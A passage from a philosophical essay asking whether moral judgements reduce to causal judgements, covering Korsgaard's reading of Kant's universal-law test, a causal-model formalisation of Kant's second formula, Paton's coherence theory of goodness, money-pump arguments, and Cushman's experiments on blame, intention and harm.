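Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* that rules of action must take "their whole character and colour" from the end they serve. In a later passage, which Korsgaard quotes, he said that Kant fails "almost grotesquely" to find any contradiction in the universal adoption of immoral rules. According to Mill, Kant shows only that nobody would choose the consequences. If Mill is right, Kant's test of the lying promise is an argument from bad effects.

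Kant does mention an effect, the loss of trust, but Anton's lie does not cause it. If nobody finds out about the lie, people will go on trusting promises and lending money as before. In the formula V(a), which adds up the possible outcomes of a single act, the world in which everybody lies would have a probability close to zero. Mill's charge therefore has to be that Kant judged rules by the results of everyone following them, a view now known as rule-utilitarianism.

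Korsgaard replies that the word "contradiction" has no meaning on this reading. One could give it a meaning by defining a rational person as someone who opposes bad consequences, so that she contradicts herself if she wills a law that produces them. But this definition would assume much of what Kant hoped to prove, which is that rational people will be moral.

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel thought the test was empty. He discussed another of Kant's examples, in which a man considers keeping money that someone has deposited with him. Kant argued that if everyone did this, there would be no deposits. According to a summary of Hegel's essay that Korsgaard quotes, Hegel answers that there is no contradiction in a world without deposits. There seems to be one only because Kant assumes, without saying why, that there ought to be property. Similarly, a world without promises may be inconvenient,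 but it is possible.

Both critics suspected Kant of relying on an unacknowledged value judgement, either that certain consequences are bad or that a certain institution is worth having. If they were right, the test would depend on ranking results after all.

### Korsgaard's reading

Korsgaard distinguishes three ways of understanding the contradiction. On the logical reading, Anton's act would be inconceivable if everyone acted on his maxim, because promises to repay would no longer exist. On the teleological reading, the maxim could not be a law in a system of nature in which every instinct and type of action serves a purpose. On the practical reading, which she defends, Anton's maxim would defeat his own purpose if everyone acted on it.

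We can put this in the notation used earlier for probabilities. Suppose that nine lenders in ten would believe Anton as things are, and that none would believe him if every needy borrower lied. Then

P(money | false promise, things as they are) = 0.9

P(money | false promise, everyone in need lies) = 0

Anton chooses to lie because the first figure is high. When he wills his maxim as a law, he wills a world in which that figure is zero. Neither line contains a value v. We need to know only that Anton is trying to get the money. We do not have to decide whether he ought to have it or whether it would be bad for lending to collapse.

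This gives Korsgaard an answer to both charges. She can grant Hegel that a world without promises contains no contradiction, because the contradiction arises only when Anton tries to use a promise in such a world. Anton, not Kant, needs the institution to exist. Against Mill, she can say that universal lying matters because it would thwart Anton's purpose, whether or not anyone would regret it.

Her reading also answers an objection from the British philosopher F. H. Bradley. If everyone helped the poor, there would be no poor people left to help, so the test seems to forbid charity. Korsgaard points out that the purpose of charity is to relieve poverty, and a world without poverty achieves that purpose better.

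The same account covers the man who refuses to help others. According to *About the Groundwork*, the difference is that universal lying would thwart an end Anton merely happens to have, while universal indifference would thwart one the other man necessarily has as a rational agent, namely his own happiness or well-being. Korsgaard suggests different examples of necessary ends, such as being effective in pursuing one's aims and free to adopt new ones.

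This reading does not establish the full reduction. Anton can answer the causal question of whether a lie would still work if everybody lied, and he can do so without judging that anything is good. But he can accept the answer and still ask why it should stop him, since in fact not everybody will lie. Korsgaard agrees that the test does not answer this. The contradiction arises only when the maxim is made a universal law, so it does not follow that Anton contradicts himself when he lies. People can use the test to apply the categorical imperative, but Kant needed a separate argument to show why they must obey it. In outline, her version is that a purpose gives a person sufficient reason to act only if the connection between purpose and act could hold for everyone. Facts about lenders cannot establish this claim, because it is about what counts as a reason.

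### What the practical reading leaves unsolved

Korsgaard argues against the logical reading with a case adapted from Paul Dietrichson, in which a mother resolves to kill any baby of hers that cries at night more than average, so that she can get enough sleep. Promising depends on a convention that too much lying can destroy, but no amount of killing will make killing impossible. A world in which all mothers follow this maxim is horrible, but it is conceivable.

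Korsgaard's own reading does better with some kinds of violence. Someone who kills a rival to get a job wants to keep the job, but in a world where people routinely killed for jobs, he would soon be killed for it. Korsgaard takes from Mill the idea that nothing is much use to us unless we are secure in having it, and argues that violence cannot be a universal method because it would destroy that security. But it is hard to see how this helps with the mother who kills her baby so that she can sleep. She is no longer a baby, so making this a universal law would not threaten her sleep, unless we add that she might not have survived her own infancy.

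Korsgaard concedes that killing out of hatred or revenge is harder to deal with, because the killer wants only an immediate result and would get it even if everyone did the same. Her reading also yields no argument against suicide when the person wants release from misery, although Kant thought his test forbade it. She suggests that the test works best against the ordinary temptation to make an exception of oneself, and badly when the purpose itself is at fault. She also leaves open which purposes are essential to the will and how to show that they are.

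The test may forbid innocent acts too. Elena shops at seven in the morning because the shop is empty then. If everyone did so for that reason, the shop would be full, and her purpose would fail just as Anton's does. We could avoid this verdict by restating her maxim as "I will shop whenever it is least crowded", since customers who all followed that rule would spread out through the day. But then the verdict depends on how we word the maxim, and we seem to be choosing the wording because we already know that Elena has done nothing wrong. The case also counts against the view that wrongness simply consists in a method's failing when everybody uses it. The wrongness of Anton's lie presumably has something to do with the person he deceives, and Elena deceives nobody.

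Some scholars doubt that this is what Kant meant. Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, argues that the practical reading is less faithful to the text than the logical one. Korsgaard says that Kant's writing contains language supporting all three readings, and she argues for the practical one mainly on philosophical grounds. The wider ambition of using the universal-law formula to decide which acts are right has less support. Bagnoli (2021), in *The Practical Significance of Kant's Categorical Imperative*, reports an "overwhelming consensus" that the formula does not provide a procedure for doing so.

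### Using a person as a means

Kant's second formula requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. Anton fails this test because he uses the lender for a purpose that the lender could not possibly share. The formula also applies more directly to the cases of revenge and the crying baby, because it concerns what the killer does to the victim, whether or not the method would still work if everyone used it.

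To apply Kant's formula, one has to know what causes what. Whether a man uses his neighbour as a means depends on whether something that happens to the neighbour helps bring about the man's goal. Felix Lindner and Martin Mose Bentzen, who work on the ethics of robots, made this explicit in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) by translating the formula into causal models that a computer can check. Each model lists the available acts, the background conditions, the possible consequences and the people involved. Its equations specify which events produce which others, and it also includes the goals of each act and whether each event affects a person for better or worse.

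One event counts as a cause of another if both occur and the second would not have occurred without the first. Lindner and Bentzen then define the moral terms:

- An act treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals affects her for the better and none affects her for the worse.
- On their first reading, an act treats someone as a means if it brings about something that affects her and that in turn causes one of the goals. (The act itself can play this part.)
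- On their second reading, it treats her as a means if any of its direct consequences affects her, whether or not this helps to achieve a goal.
- An act is permissible if it treats as an end everyone whom it treats as a means.

In their version of the lying promise, Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice with the goal of keeping it forever. The borrowing affects Alice and brings about his goal, so he treats her as a means on both readings. His goal makes her worse off, so he does not treat her as an end, and the act is impermissible under the model.

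Their most instructive example contains no harm at all. Bob gives Alice flowers because her delight will please Celia. The model has two equations:

Alice is happy := Bob gives flowers

Celia is happy := Alice is happy

If Bob's only goal is Celia's happiness, he is not permitted to give the flowers, because he uses Alice's happiness without aiming at it. If he also aims at Alice's happiness, he is permitted to give them. The equations and the effects on everyone are the same in both cases, but the verdict changes. Lindner and Bentzen note that utilitarianism would permit the gift either way. They admit that their principle is demanding. For instance, it requires a taxi passenger to include the driver's earnings among her goals.

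The definitions fit Kant only loosely. He asked whether the other person could share the end of the act, while the model checks whether the goal benefits that person. Suppose a woman lies to a sick friend solely to spare the friend distress. The lie affects the friend and serves a goal that is good for her, so the model permits it, just as it permits a man to amputate his own leg to survive. Kant would have objected that the friend never had a chance to agree. Lindner and Bentzen say they are not trying to get close to a correct interpretation of Kant, and that their model cannot handle his example of the man who neglects his talents. Their simple test of causation also fails when an event has two sufficient causes, as when someone shoots a man who is about to die of poison.

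The models still show that Kantians need causal knowledge. Kant wrote that people need judgement sharpened by experience to see where moral laws apply. This qualifies his claim that an inexperienced person can see at once that a lying promise is wrong, since even Anton has to know that people stop trusting those who regularly deceive them. If Bob wrongly believes he can repay Alice, he may have been careless, but he has not made a lying promise.

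Bob's goal is a fact about his psychology, and a reductionist can count it among the causes of what he does, so the flowers do not show that a Kantian verdict involves more than causal facts. A runaway tram is a better test. Someone can divert it from a track with five people on it to a track with one. On the first reading, she does not treat the one person as a means, since his death does nothing to save the others, and she may pull the lever. On the second reading, she does treat him as a means, because pulling the lever kills him. None of her goals benefits him, so she may not pull it. The equations, her goals and the effects on everyone are the same in both cases, and the verdicts differ because the two readings define "means" differently. Lindner and Bentzen leave the choice between the readings to whoever builds the model. A reductionist may hope that some further causal fact would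 settle which reading is right, but that fact would have to be about something other than the tram, the lever and the six people on the tracks.

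## What is the coherence of a good will?

Kant found the goodness of a will in the principle on which it acts. In *The Good Will* (1927), the Scottish philosopher H. J. Paton, who later wrote a commentary on Kant, looked for it in how a person's acts and purposes fit with one another and with what other people are trying to do. According to the Gifford Lectures' *Herbert James Paton*, his Oxford tutor had interested him in the idealism of the Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce.

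Paton subtitled his book "a study in the coherence theory of goodness". On this theory, things are good only as the objects of some kind of willing, whereas Moore thought that goodness was a simple quality that things have in themselves. A will is good in so far as it is coherent, and each kind of coherence has its own kind of goodness. Similarly, on the coherence theory of truth, a belief is true if it belongs to a system of beliefs that support one another. In a later lecture, *Morality and Religion*, Paton compared the coherent whole that people aim at when they act with the logical whole that they aim at when they think.

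Paton distinguished several levels of willing, and what is good at one level may be bad at another. So the first claim is not the view that wanting a thing makes it good, though it can sound like it.

### From impulse to policy

On her way home, Helen hears someone playing the cello in a railway station and stops to listen. At that moment she simply wills to hear the music, and the music is good as the object of her willing. Paton called this the immediate good. It is the only kind of good in a life of impulse, and such a life soon leads to conflict. Helen also wants to catch her train, and neither impulse gives her a basis for choosing between them.

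A year later Helen decides to become a professional cellist. She practises at six every morning, takes a dull job with regular hours and stops going to late parties. Paton called this kind of plan a policy. Scales and early nights have little immediate appeal, but they are now good for her because they fit into what she is doing with her life. Paton called this economic goodness, though it has no special connection with money. Croce had used "economic" for conduct that a Gifford Lectures summary describes as a pre-moral adjustment to practical situations.

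Helen's policies also have to fit one another. If she also plans to train as a surgeon, each plan may be sensible on its own but hopeless when combined with the other. Doing the same thing every day is closer to what Paton called "wooden consistency" than to coherence. If Helen practises at six with an inflamed wrist because she always practises at six, she is being consistent, but a day's rest would fit her policy better.

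In the later lecture, Paton treated these levels as degrees of rationality and freedom. A drug addict may be highly rational about getting his supply, yet he is free "only in a cage". Someone who refuses to wreck his happiness for a craving is freer, because he can fit his needs into an organised life. But an organised life need not be a good one. Helen could improve her chances of a job by falsely telling an orchestra that her rival drinks, and the lie might suit her policy perfectly.

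### The will among other wills

When Helen joins a string quartet, she can no longer carry out her policy alone. She wills that the four of them play Schubert on Friday, which can happen only if the other three will it too. Paton found this kind of willing in families, games, trade and the state. Games show that coherent wills need not have the same ends. Two chess players each want to win, and only one can. But both also want to play chess, and neither can if the other ignores the rules.

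The quartet might agree to spread the rumour about the rival, and its members would then be acting in harmony. Paton therefore required more than harmony within a group: a morally good will is coherent as a member of an all-inclusive society of coherent wills. That society includes the rival, the people who would believe the rumour, and the couple downstairs who want to sleep until seven. Helen therefore moves her morning practice to a church hall and refuses to spread the rumour, even though the quartet may break up over her refusal.

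Paton agreed with Kant that a good will is good apart from its results, but he added that someone who strives to do her duty is not "striving only to strive". If Helen writes to warn her rival about the rumour, it is because she wants him to know. If she did not care whether the letter arrived, she would only be pretending to warn him.

### An end that runs through the action

Helen's scales make her play better, so her policy can be described as a chain of causes that ends in a career. W. G. de Burgh, another British philosopher, objected to descriptions of this kind in *Action Sub Ratione Boni*, a chapter of his Gifford lectures *From Morality to Religion* (1938). The Latin phrase refers to action done because something seems good.

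De Burgh allowed that some acts are just means. The archaeologist Heinrich Schliemann went into trade to make money for his excavations, and could have started digging sooner if someone had given him the money. But de Burgh thought this model fails even for building up a business or getting a bill through Parliament. The stages of such a project are no more means to the final result than the scenes of a play are means to its last scene. A director would not reach her goal more efficiently by cutting the earlier scenes. In de Burgh's view, the end is present throughout the action as the form that unifies it, and it becomes more definite as the work goes on. He thought that, strictly speaking, "means" applies to the facts a person has to survey before acting, such as the time of a train or the structure of a rock she is about to climb.

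A reductionist could answer that each stage of a bill's passage still helps to cause the next. De Burgh did not have to deny this, because the question is what makes the stages worth going through. Helen plays scales to improve her technique, so if a pill could perfect it overnight, she might take it and never play another scale. But no pill could replace an evening of playing Schubert in a quartet with her friends, because that is what she wants to do. She may also value the evening's effects, but it belongs in her life as part of a whole.

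The same is true when purposes conflict. If Helen has promised to play in Leeds and in Cardiff on the same evening, the promises clash as soon as she has made them both, even though neither has yet had any effect. She needs causal knowledge to see the clash, since it depends on how fast trains run. But saying that the promises conflict does not mean that one affects the other. The Cambridge philosopher A. C. Ewing discussed the coherence theory in a chapter called *The Coherence Theory of Ethics, and Some Other Non-naturalist Definitions* (1948). As the title indicates, he did not consider it an attempt to reduce goodness to natural facts.

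### When a true belief about means is not enough

Choosing good means is the lowest form of the coherence that Paton described. It also looks like the reductionist's best case, because "this will bring about my end" is plainly a causal judgement. Korsgaard argued in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) that even choosing means requires more than a causal judgement. She noted that most philosophers assume that reason requires us to take the means to our ends, but have not explained what gives this requirement its authority.

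Martin wants to save an infected tooth and knows that only a dentist can save it, but he stays at home because he is afraid of the drill. He seems to be making a mistake, although everything he believes is true.

In the empiricist tradition that descends from Hume, a desire and a belief about means together move a person to act. Suppose Martin's end is whatever he most wants when he acts. Then his staying at home shows that his end was to avoid the drill, and he took excellent means to it. We could say the same whatever he did, so he can never fail to take the means to his end. Korsgaard objected that this account cannot explain how the requirement to take the means to one's ends guides anyone, since nobody can be guided by a rule that is impossible to break.

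Rationalists say that Martin has overlooked the truth that one ought to take the means to one's ends. But if we tell him so, he may agree and still stay at home. If his beliefs about the dentist did not commit him to going, it is hard to see how one more belief could. He would seem to need a further principle that he ought to act on the first. Korsgaard objects that rationalists cannot explain how the requirement motivates people.

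Her own answer is that the requirement comes from Martin's autonomy, his capacity to govern himself. When he makes saving the tooth his end, he commits himself to doing what that requires. The American philosopher Brand Blanshard drew a related distinction in *The Dialectic of Reason and Feeling in British Ethics*. If my neighbour's house is on fire and only the fire brigade can save it, ringing them is causally necessary. But if I recognise a duty to save the house and reject the only means of doing so, I am at fault for being inconsistent.

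Korsgaard also concluded, more ambitiously, that the instrumental principle "cannot stand alone", as an abstract of *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* puts it. She held that nothing requires us to take the means to any end unless some principles direct us to adopt certain ends. One reason she might think so is that if Martin may drop any end as soon as pursuing it becomes unpleasant, he can always escape the dentist by ceasing to care about his tooth, and his commitment will never hold him to anything.

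This conclusion is harder to accept. In *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, Wallace (2001) agrees with Korsgaard that choice involves more than belief and desire, but he points out that people can show what he calls cleverness even in pursuing ends they do not endorse. A man who thinks he ought not to be having an affair still makes a mistake if he leaves the hotel receipt in his coat. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* likewise defends Kant's account of hypothetical imperatives without Korsgaard's claim that some ends are required.

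Finlay, whose end-relational theory of "ought" also starts from people's ends, doubts that there is any such requirement. In *Against All Reason?*, he argues that a genuine requirement to take the means must be one that we can reasonably expect people to comply with and that they can violate. He finds that every version he examines, including Korsgaard's, fails one of these conditions. Perhaps, then, Martin is not irrational, and his fear is stronger than his wish to keep the tooth.

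Even if Finlay is right, a causal belief does not commit anyone to acting. A man who did not mind losing his teeth could know as much about dentists as Martin does and have no reason to make an appointment. The dispute is over whether a desire is enough to give Martin a reason, or whether he must also commit himself. Paton's theory requires the commitment, because a strong desire to be a cellist is not a policy.

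### Preferences that nobody can exploit

Decision theorists also talk about coherence, but they mean something much weaker, namely that a person's preferences are consistent enough to protect her from a sure loss. Iris, for example, prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to Oslo and Oslo to Rome. She has a ticket to Rome and pays £1 to exchange it for a ticket to Oslo, another £1 to exchange that for Paris, and a third to exchange Paris for Rome. She welcomed every exchange, but she has a ticket to Rome again and £3 less. Decision theorists call this a money pump.

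Iris would be safe from this pump if her preferences were transitive, so that preferring Rome to Paris and Paris to Oslo meant preferring Rome to Oslo. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences meet this condition and a few others, we can assign a number u to each outcome so that she always prefers the option with the higher expected u.

Some philosophers doubt that money pumps prove much. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, rejects the inference from how rational agents behave over time to what they may rationally prefer. Joe Carlsmith, an American philosopher, points out that Iris could foresee the trades, choose one city and stick to it. He thinks there are better arguments for transitivity. In one, someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. She is offered two lotteries, one with an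 even chance of apples or pears and the other with an even chance of oranges or grapes. The first seems better because she prefers apples to oranges and pears to grapes. But the second also seems better, because she prefers grapes to apples and oranges to pears. She cannot choose each lottery over the other.

Suppose, then, that rational preferences must be consistent in this sense. A man whose only aim is to torture as many people as possible can easily meet this standard. He always prefers more victims to fewer, so his preferences never form a cycle that someone could exploit to take his money through a series of trades. If the kindest person alive has preferences that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, the exact opposite preferences satisfy them too, because we can represent those by replacing the person's utility function u with −u.

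Philosophers often call this man Caligula, after the Roman emperor. Allan Gibbard (2007) gives the wrongness of torturing people for fun as an example of a moral truth so clear that stating it seems pointless, though he also asks why we should trust the intuitions from which moral reasoning starts. If a good will required only consistent preferences, we would have to give up one of the moral beliefs we are surest of.

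### Whether coherence can exclude the torturer

Caligula could also do well by Paton's standard of economic goodness. He may plan carefully, control his temper and let nothing distract him, but that hardly counts in his favour. *Consistency of character and the character of evil* even defends the view that an evil character is a consistently vicious one. On this view, morality moves an evil person little, not at all, or perversely, but the person need not have any one vice to an extreme degree.

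Paton therefore had to exclude Caligula at the social level. In a passage Blanshard quotes, Paton says that deliberate cruelty is wrong as certainly as two and two make four, and that people cannot consistently will it if they are "trying to live coherent lives in the service of a coherent society". Caligula can accept the second claim, because he is not trying to serve a coherent society.

To condemn him, Paton has to add that a will is worse for leaving other people out, which may be just what we wanted the theory to explain. De Burgh had a similar worry about defining the good as the end that harmoniously satisfies all desires. He called the definition circular because it excludes evil desires from the start and counts only the good ones.

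Coherence alone also doesn't determine whose will is at fault, or who should change, when two wills conflict. If Caligula wants to torture a prisoner who wants to go free, the prisoner could end the conflict by coming to want what Caligula wants.

Paton could reply that everyone can will to live free from torture and succeed, whereas Caligula can succeed only by overriding someone else's will. If the prisoner came to welcome the torture, Caligula would no longer be breaking the prisoner's will and might well lose interest. So Caligula cannot keep his purpose in any coherent society that includes his victims. This reply does not assume that cruelty is wrong, and it would also explain much of what is wrong with theft and fraud.

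Paton's theory assumes that the society must include the victims. Coherence among only Caligula and his friends is still coherence, and we reject it because we already think that the prisoner's will matters as much as theirs. Paton can fairly say that he was explaining what moral goodness is, not trying to convert Caligula. But then the requirement that the society include everyone is a moral premise of his theory, and he has not derived it from coherence alone.

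### Thieves and contented slaves

A whole society might be as coherent and as wicked as Caligula. Blanshard reports that the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick raised a small-scale version of this problem for the Golden Rule, "Do to others as you would have them do to you." Many people would gladly help you steal if you helped them in return. Sidgwick replaced the rule with the principle that the mere fact that A and B are different people cannot make it right for A to treat B in a way that it would be wrong for B to treat A. But two thieves who approve of each other's thefts can accept this principle too.

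Consistency puts pressure on people who have already condemned something. Blanshard retells the biblical story of King David, who took Uriah's wife and then swore that a rich man who had stolen a poor man's lamb deserved to die. When the prophet Nathan told David that he was that man, David saw that he had condemned himself. But he would have been just as consistent if he had not objected to the theft of the lamb.

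Paton had a better answer to the case of the thieves than Sidgwick's principle provides. The gang is coherent only because it leaves out the people it robs. Its members may be really loyal to one another, and Paton's theory can count this loyalty as a kind of goodness, just as it can count the quartet's harmony, without approving of the gang.

A harder case is a society that leaves nobody out, such as a country where slaves learn from birth to want only to serve, and where masters and slaves are equally content. Nobody's will conflicts with anyone else's. Paton could answer that he required a society of coherent wills, so each member must have a coherent will of her own. A woman whose masters have trained her never to form a policy has hardly any will for others to cohere with. In *Morality and Religion*, he also wrote that a good person tries to establish a society whose members respect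 themselves and one another, and the contented slaves do not meet that description.

This reply seems right about the slaves, but it works because Paton now requires the wills that fit together to belong to free people who respect one another, and respect is a moral idea. His standard was an ideal community that he thought people could realise only imperfectly in this world, and the last chapter of *The Good Will* discusses the revolutionary as well as the saint. If he had made the cruder demand that a good will fit society as it is, everyone who opposed slavery while most people accepted it would have counted as having a bad will.

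Blanshard's criticism of Samuel Clarke, an eighteenth-century clergyman and rationalist, suggests another doubt. Clarke held that a man who refuses to treat others as he wants them to treat him contradicts himself, much as if he called two numbers both equal and unequal. Blanshard replied that a man incapable of feeling could follow Clarke's reasoning but would not understand what people mean when they call torturers "dastardly". Paton's view is less open to this objection, because wills involve wanting things as well as judging them. Still, someone could notice that Caligula's will conflicts with his prisoner's, as one notices a conflict in a timetable, without seeing what is terrible about it.

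### What it costs to become coherent

Carlsmith's doubts are about people who are not already coherent, which includes nearly everyone. In his example, many people believe that it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to avoid ruining an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally significant difference between the two cases. These beliefs cannot all be true. Someone could remove the inconsistency by giving her money away, by finding a difference between the cases or by deciding that she may let the nearby child drown, and consistency alone gives her no reason to choose one of these over the others.

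A person who believes in objective moral truths can say that at least one of the beliefs must be false and that she wants to know which. Carlsmith asks why anyone who denies that there are such truths should care that the beliefs conflict. He finds it too weak to answer that some people just like their values to be consistent. If consistency is only one thing a person happens to want, it is unclear why it should outweigh her concern about suffering and death. He adds that strict consistency is not a matter of taste, because nobody can both buy the suit and not buy it, however little she cares about being systematic.

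Another answer is that inconsistent people lose money. Carlsmith replies that becoming consistent also means giving something up. Iris had some reason for each of her preferences among Rome, Paris and Oslo, and to make them transitive she has to abandon one. She may care about each preference more than she cares about £3. She could also become coherent in many ways, and avoiding the loss gives her no reason to choose one over another. Telling her that she will get more of what she values doesn't help, because she still has to decide what she values.

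These arguments do not show that systematic ethics is pointless, and Carlsmith does not think it is. He rejects two defences of it and offers a more positive account in a second essay. Paton's theory suggests a different defence. Helen practises in the mornings because she is trying to become a cellist, not because she likes coherence or because it benefits her. Fitting her mornings to that purpose is part of trying, and anyone who pursues an aim over time needs some such coherence. But this explains only why she needs enough coherence to carry out her purposes, and an occasional inconsistency about holidays will not stop her from becoming a cellist.

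It also leaves Carlsmith's problem of choice unsolved. Suppose that Helen's father falls ill and she cannot both look after him and tour with the quartet. She could build a coherent life around either. Paton would tell her to consider the wills of her father and the other three players as well as her own, and he accepted that this could be painful, giving much of a chapter to sacrifice. But if her father wants her at home and the other players want her on tour, she still has to judge whose claim is stronger, and she cannot settle that by asking which choice would make her more coherent.

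## Do people's moral judgements follow from their judgements of cause?

Psychologists can study the kind of thinking Helen does when she weighs her father's claim against the quartet's, so we can also read the reduction as a psychological hypothesis. On this reading, people first work out what caused what, and their moral judgements follow from that. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) defend something similar for blame, which is only one kind of moral judgement. In their view, people who see a broken window must establish that somebody caused the damage before they can blame anyone for it.

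### Wrongness and blame

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) describes two men who drive home drunk and lose control on an icy road. Hal hits a tree and Peter hits a young girl. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine, while Peter would face between two and a half and 15 years in prison for killing her. Yet their actions seem equally wrong. Cushman suspected that people judge wrongness mainly by the agent's state of mind, but judge blame and punishment partly by the harm the agent causes.

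To test this, Cushman wrote 64 short stories, with eight versions for each of eight settings. In one setting, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The eight versions cover every combination of whether Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the heat will burn it, and whether it does. Volunteers on a website each read eight stories and answered the same question about each on a seven-point scale, and 160 people answered each question. The table gives the percentage of the variation in average ratings within a setting that each factor explained.

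| Question | Agent's belief | Agent's desire | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62 | 21 | 3 |
| Was it permissible? | 63 | 21 | 3 |
| How much blame? | 50 | 13 | 22 |
| How much punishment? | 38 | 30 | 20 |

These results refute the simplest psychological version of the reduction, since whether anyone got hurt made almost no difference to how wrong participants judged the act to be. But the most important factor was still a belief about causes, namely whether Jenny thought her welding would burn her partner. Participants' judgements therefore fit Russell's theory, on which rightness depends on probable effects, better than Moore's, on which it depends on actual effects. Neither theory explains why Jenny's desire to burn her partner should make the same act worse.

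The structure of a causal chain can also affect moral judgements through what people infer from it about the agent's mind. *A Causal Proximity Effect in Moral Judgment* describes three experiments, with 1,302 participants in total, in which people judged an act more leniently if it led to harm through a longer chain or weaker links. This was mainly because the harm then seemed harder to foresee.

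A reductionist could add that a state of mind is itself part of a chain of causes. *Deconstructing intent to reconstruct morality* (Cushman, 2015) describes intentional action as a series of causal relations between mental states, actions and states of the world. Participants who judged Jenny may have been tracing causes back to her state of mind instead of forward to what happened to her partner's hand.

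Even so, Cushman's experiment cannot support the full reduction, because all his stories were about obvious harms, such as burns, broken ankles and poisoning. He varied whether the harm happened, but not whether it was bad. Participants presumably thought the harm was bad in every story, so that judgement could not explain why their ratings differed. The percentages also depend on the choice of stories. If some versions had ended in a blister and others in a death, the outcome might have explained much more of the difference in ratings.

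### Poppy seeds and hazelnuts

Cushman thought that two processes produce these judgements. In one, people start with a harm and look for whoever caused it, which contributes to blame and punishment. In the other, they start with an act and consider the agent's state of mind, which produces judgements of wrongness. To test this, he ran a third experiment in which somebody always got hurt, but the agent did not always cause it. In one version, Jenny's partner lets go of the metal in time but then picks up another hot piece and burns herself.

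Whether the agent caused the harm explained 56 per cent of the variation in blame but only 6 per cent in judgements of wrongness. Participants also blamed someone less when the intended victim was hurt in another way than when the victim escaped unhurt.

This is odd, so Cushman tested it again with a story about two runners. Brown believes that his rival Smith has a fatal allergy to poppy seeds, and sprinkles some on Smith's salad. Smith has no such allergy. In one version he is fine, and in the other he dies from an allergy to hazelnuts, which were already in the salad. Cushman asked 200 people about each version. When Smith survived, 19.5 per cent gave Brown no prison time, compared with 34.5 per cent when Smith died. In a second sample, with 100 people for each version, the figures were 16 and 45 per cent. Among people who sent Brown to prison, sentence length did not differ significantly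 between the versions.

Brown's plan and his act are the same in both stories. Cushman proposes that some participants looked for the cause of the death, decided it was the hazelnuts, and never considered what Brown had been trying to do. If he is right, these people's moral judgement followed from their causal judgement. But the result comes from a single pair of stories, and the printed text of the fatal version mistakenly says that Brown is the one allergic to hazelnuts, which may have confused participants if they read the same text. Critics have suggested that participants misunderstood the question, perhaps taking it to ask whether Brown should go to prison for Smith's death. Cushman later reported results that count against this.

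### Using a death and causing one

Most people think it acceptable to divert a runaway tram from a track with five people on it to a side track with one. In a variant called the loop, the side track rejoins the main track before the five, who survive only because the tram hits the one man and stops. One person dies in each case, but *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) reports that people typically find it less permissible to divert the tram in the loop.

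In the loop case, hitting the man is a means of saving the five, whereas in the original case his death is only a side effect. John Mikhail and Marc Hauser suggested that people have an unconscious "moral grammar", whose rules they apply as automatically as the rules of their language. One rule might be that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect.

Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, tested a different explanation, that the moral difference might come from the way we judge causes and intentions in general, even when nothing moral is at stake. They recruited 40 people at Harvard. Half read dilemmas in which one person dies and five survive, and the other half read parallel stories about trivial matters. In one dilemma, a driver rushing five patients to hospital knocks a climber off a cliff.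 In the parallel story, a driver late for the theatre knocks a rock off a cliff. Participants rated how far the agent had caused the result, how far he had intended it, and whether the act was permissible.

On a scale where 1 meant forbidden and 4 meant permissible, participants rated killing as a means 3.77 on average and killing as a side effect 4.42. They also thought the agent played a larger part in causing the death when it was a means. In the trivial stories, however, the causal ratings were almost the same (2.71 for means and 2.66 for side effects, where 1 meant that the agent played a very large part). The ratings of intention still differed (2.88 for means and 4.03 for side effects). Cushman and Young concluded that people condemn harm as a means more severely because it seems more intended.

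A second experiment, with 500 participants, supported this. In one story, a burglar escapes from a policeman by knocking over a barrel. In one version, the harm is a means of escape, because the barrel hits a bystander and the policeman stops to help. In the other, it is a side effect, because the policeman has to dive out of the barrel's way and it happens to hit a bystander too. When the agent tried to cause harm but failed, participants rated the attempt more wrong if the harm was intended as a means (5.34 out of 7) than if it was to be a side effect (4.67). When the harm was an accident, they did not judge harm as a means more harshly (2.37, against 2.76 for a side effect).

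The difference between acts and omissions does seem to depend on causal judgement. Even in the trivial stories, people who did something like knocking a rock off a cliff got an average causal rating of 1.80, compared with 3.79 for people who failed to prevent such events. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, a replication of earlier research, also found that people see a stronger causal link between acts and their outcomes than between omissions and theirs.

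Cushman and Young asked how large a part the agent played in causing the result. Someone could answer that the person at the lever caused the man's death equally in both tram cases, and still notice that hitting him saves the five only in the loop case. That is also a causal fact, so the difference between means and side effects may be a difference in causal structure, and people may infer the agent's intention from that structure. Waldmann and Dieterich (2007) offer another causal explanation in *Throwing a bomb on a person versus throwing a person on a bomb*. In two experiments, they found that people are more willing to sacrifice one person for several when the agent redirects the threat, such as the tram, than when the agent moves the victim.

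None of these explanations fully reduces moral judgements to causal ones. If people have a moral grammar, they still need a rule that using a death as a means is worse than causing one as a side effect. If Cushman and Young are right, people still have to infer "he acted worse" from "he intended the death more". The causal structure is an input to both judgements, but it does not include the claim that one structure is worse than the other.

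### The professor and the pens

The reduction also requires that people judge causes before they make the moral judgement. Cushman and Young's results cast some doubt on this. Participants gave the agent a larger causal role when a death was a means than when it was a side effect, but made no such distinction when the outcome was a rock falling off a cliff. Cushman and Young suspected that moral disapproval had influenced the causal ratings. They cite an earlier study by Mark Alicke, in which a driver racing home crashes on a slippery road. People thought he had done more to cause the crash if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present.

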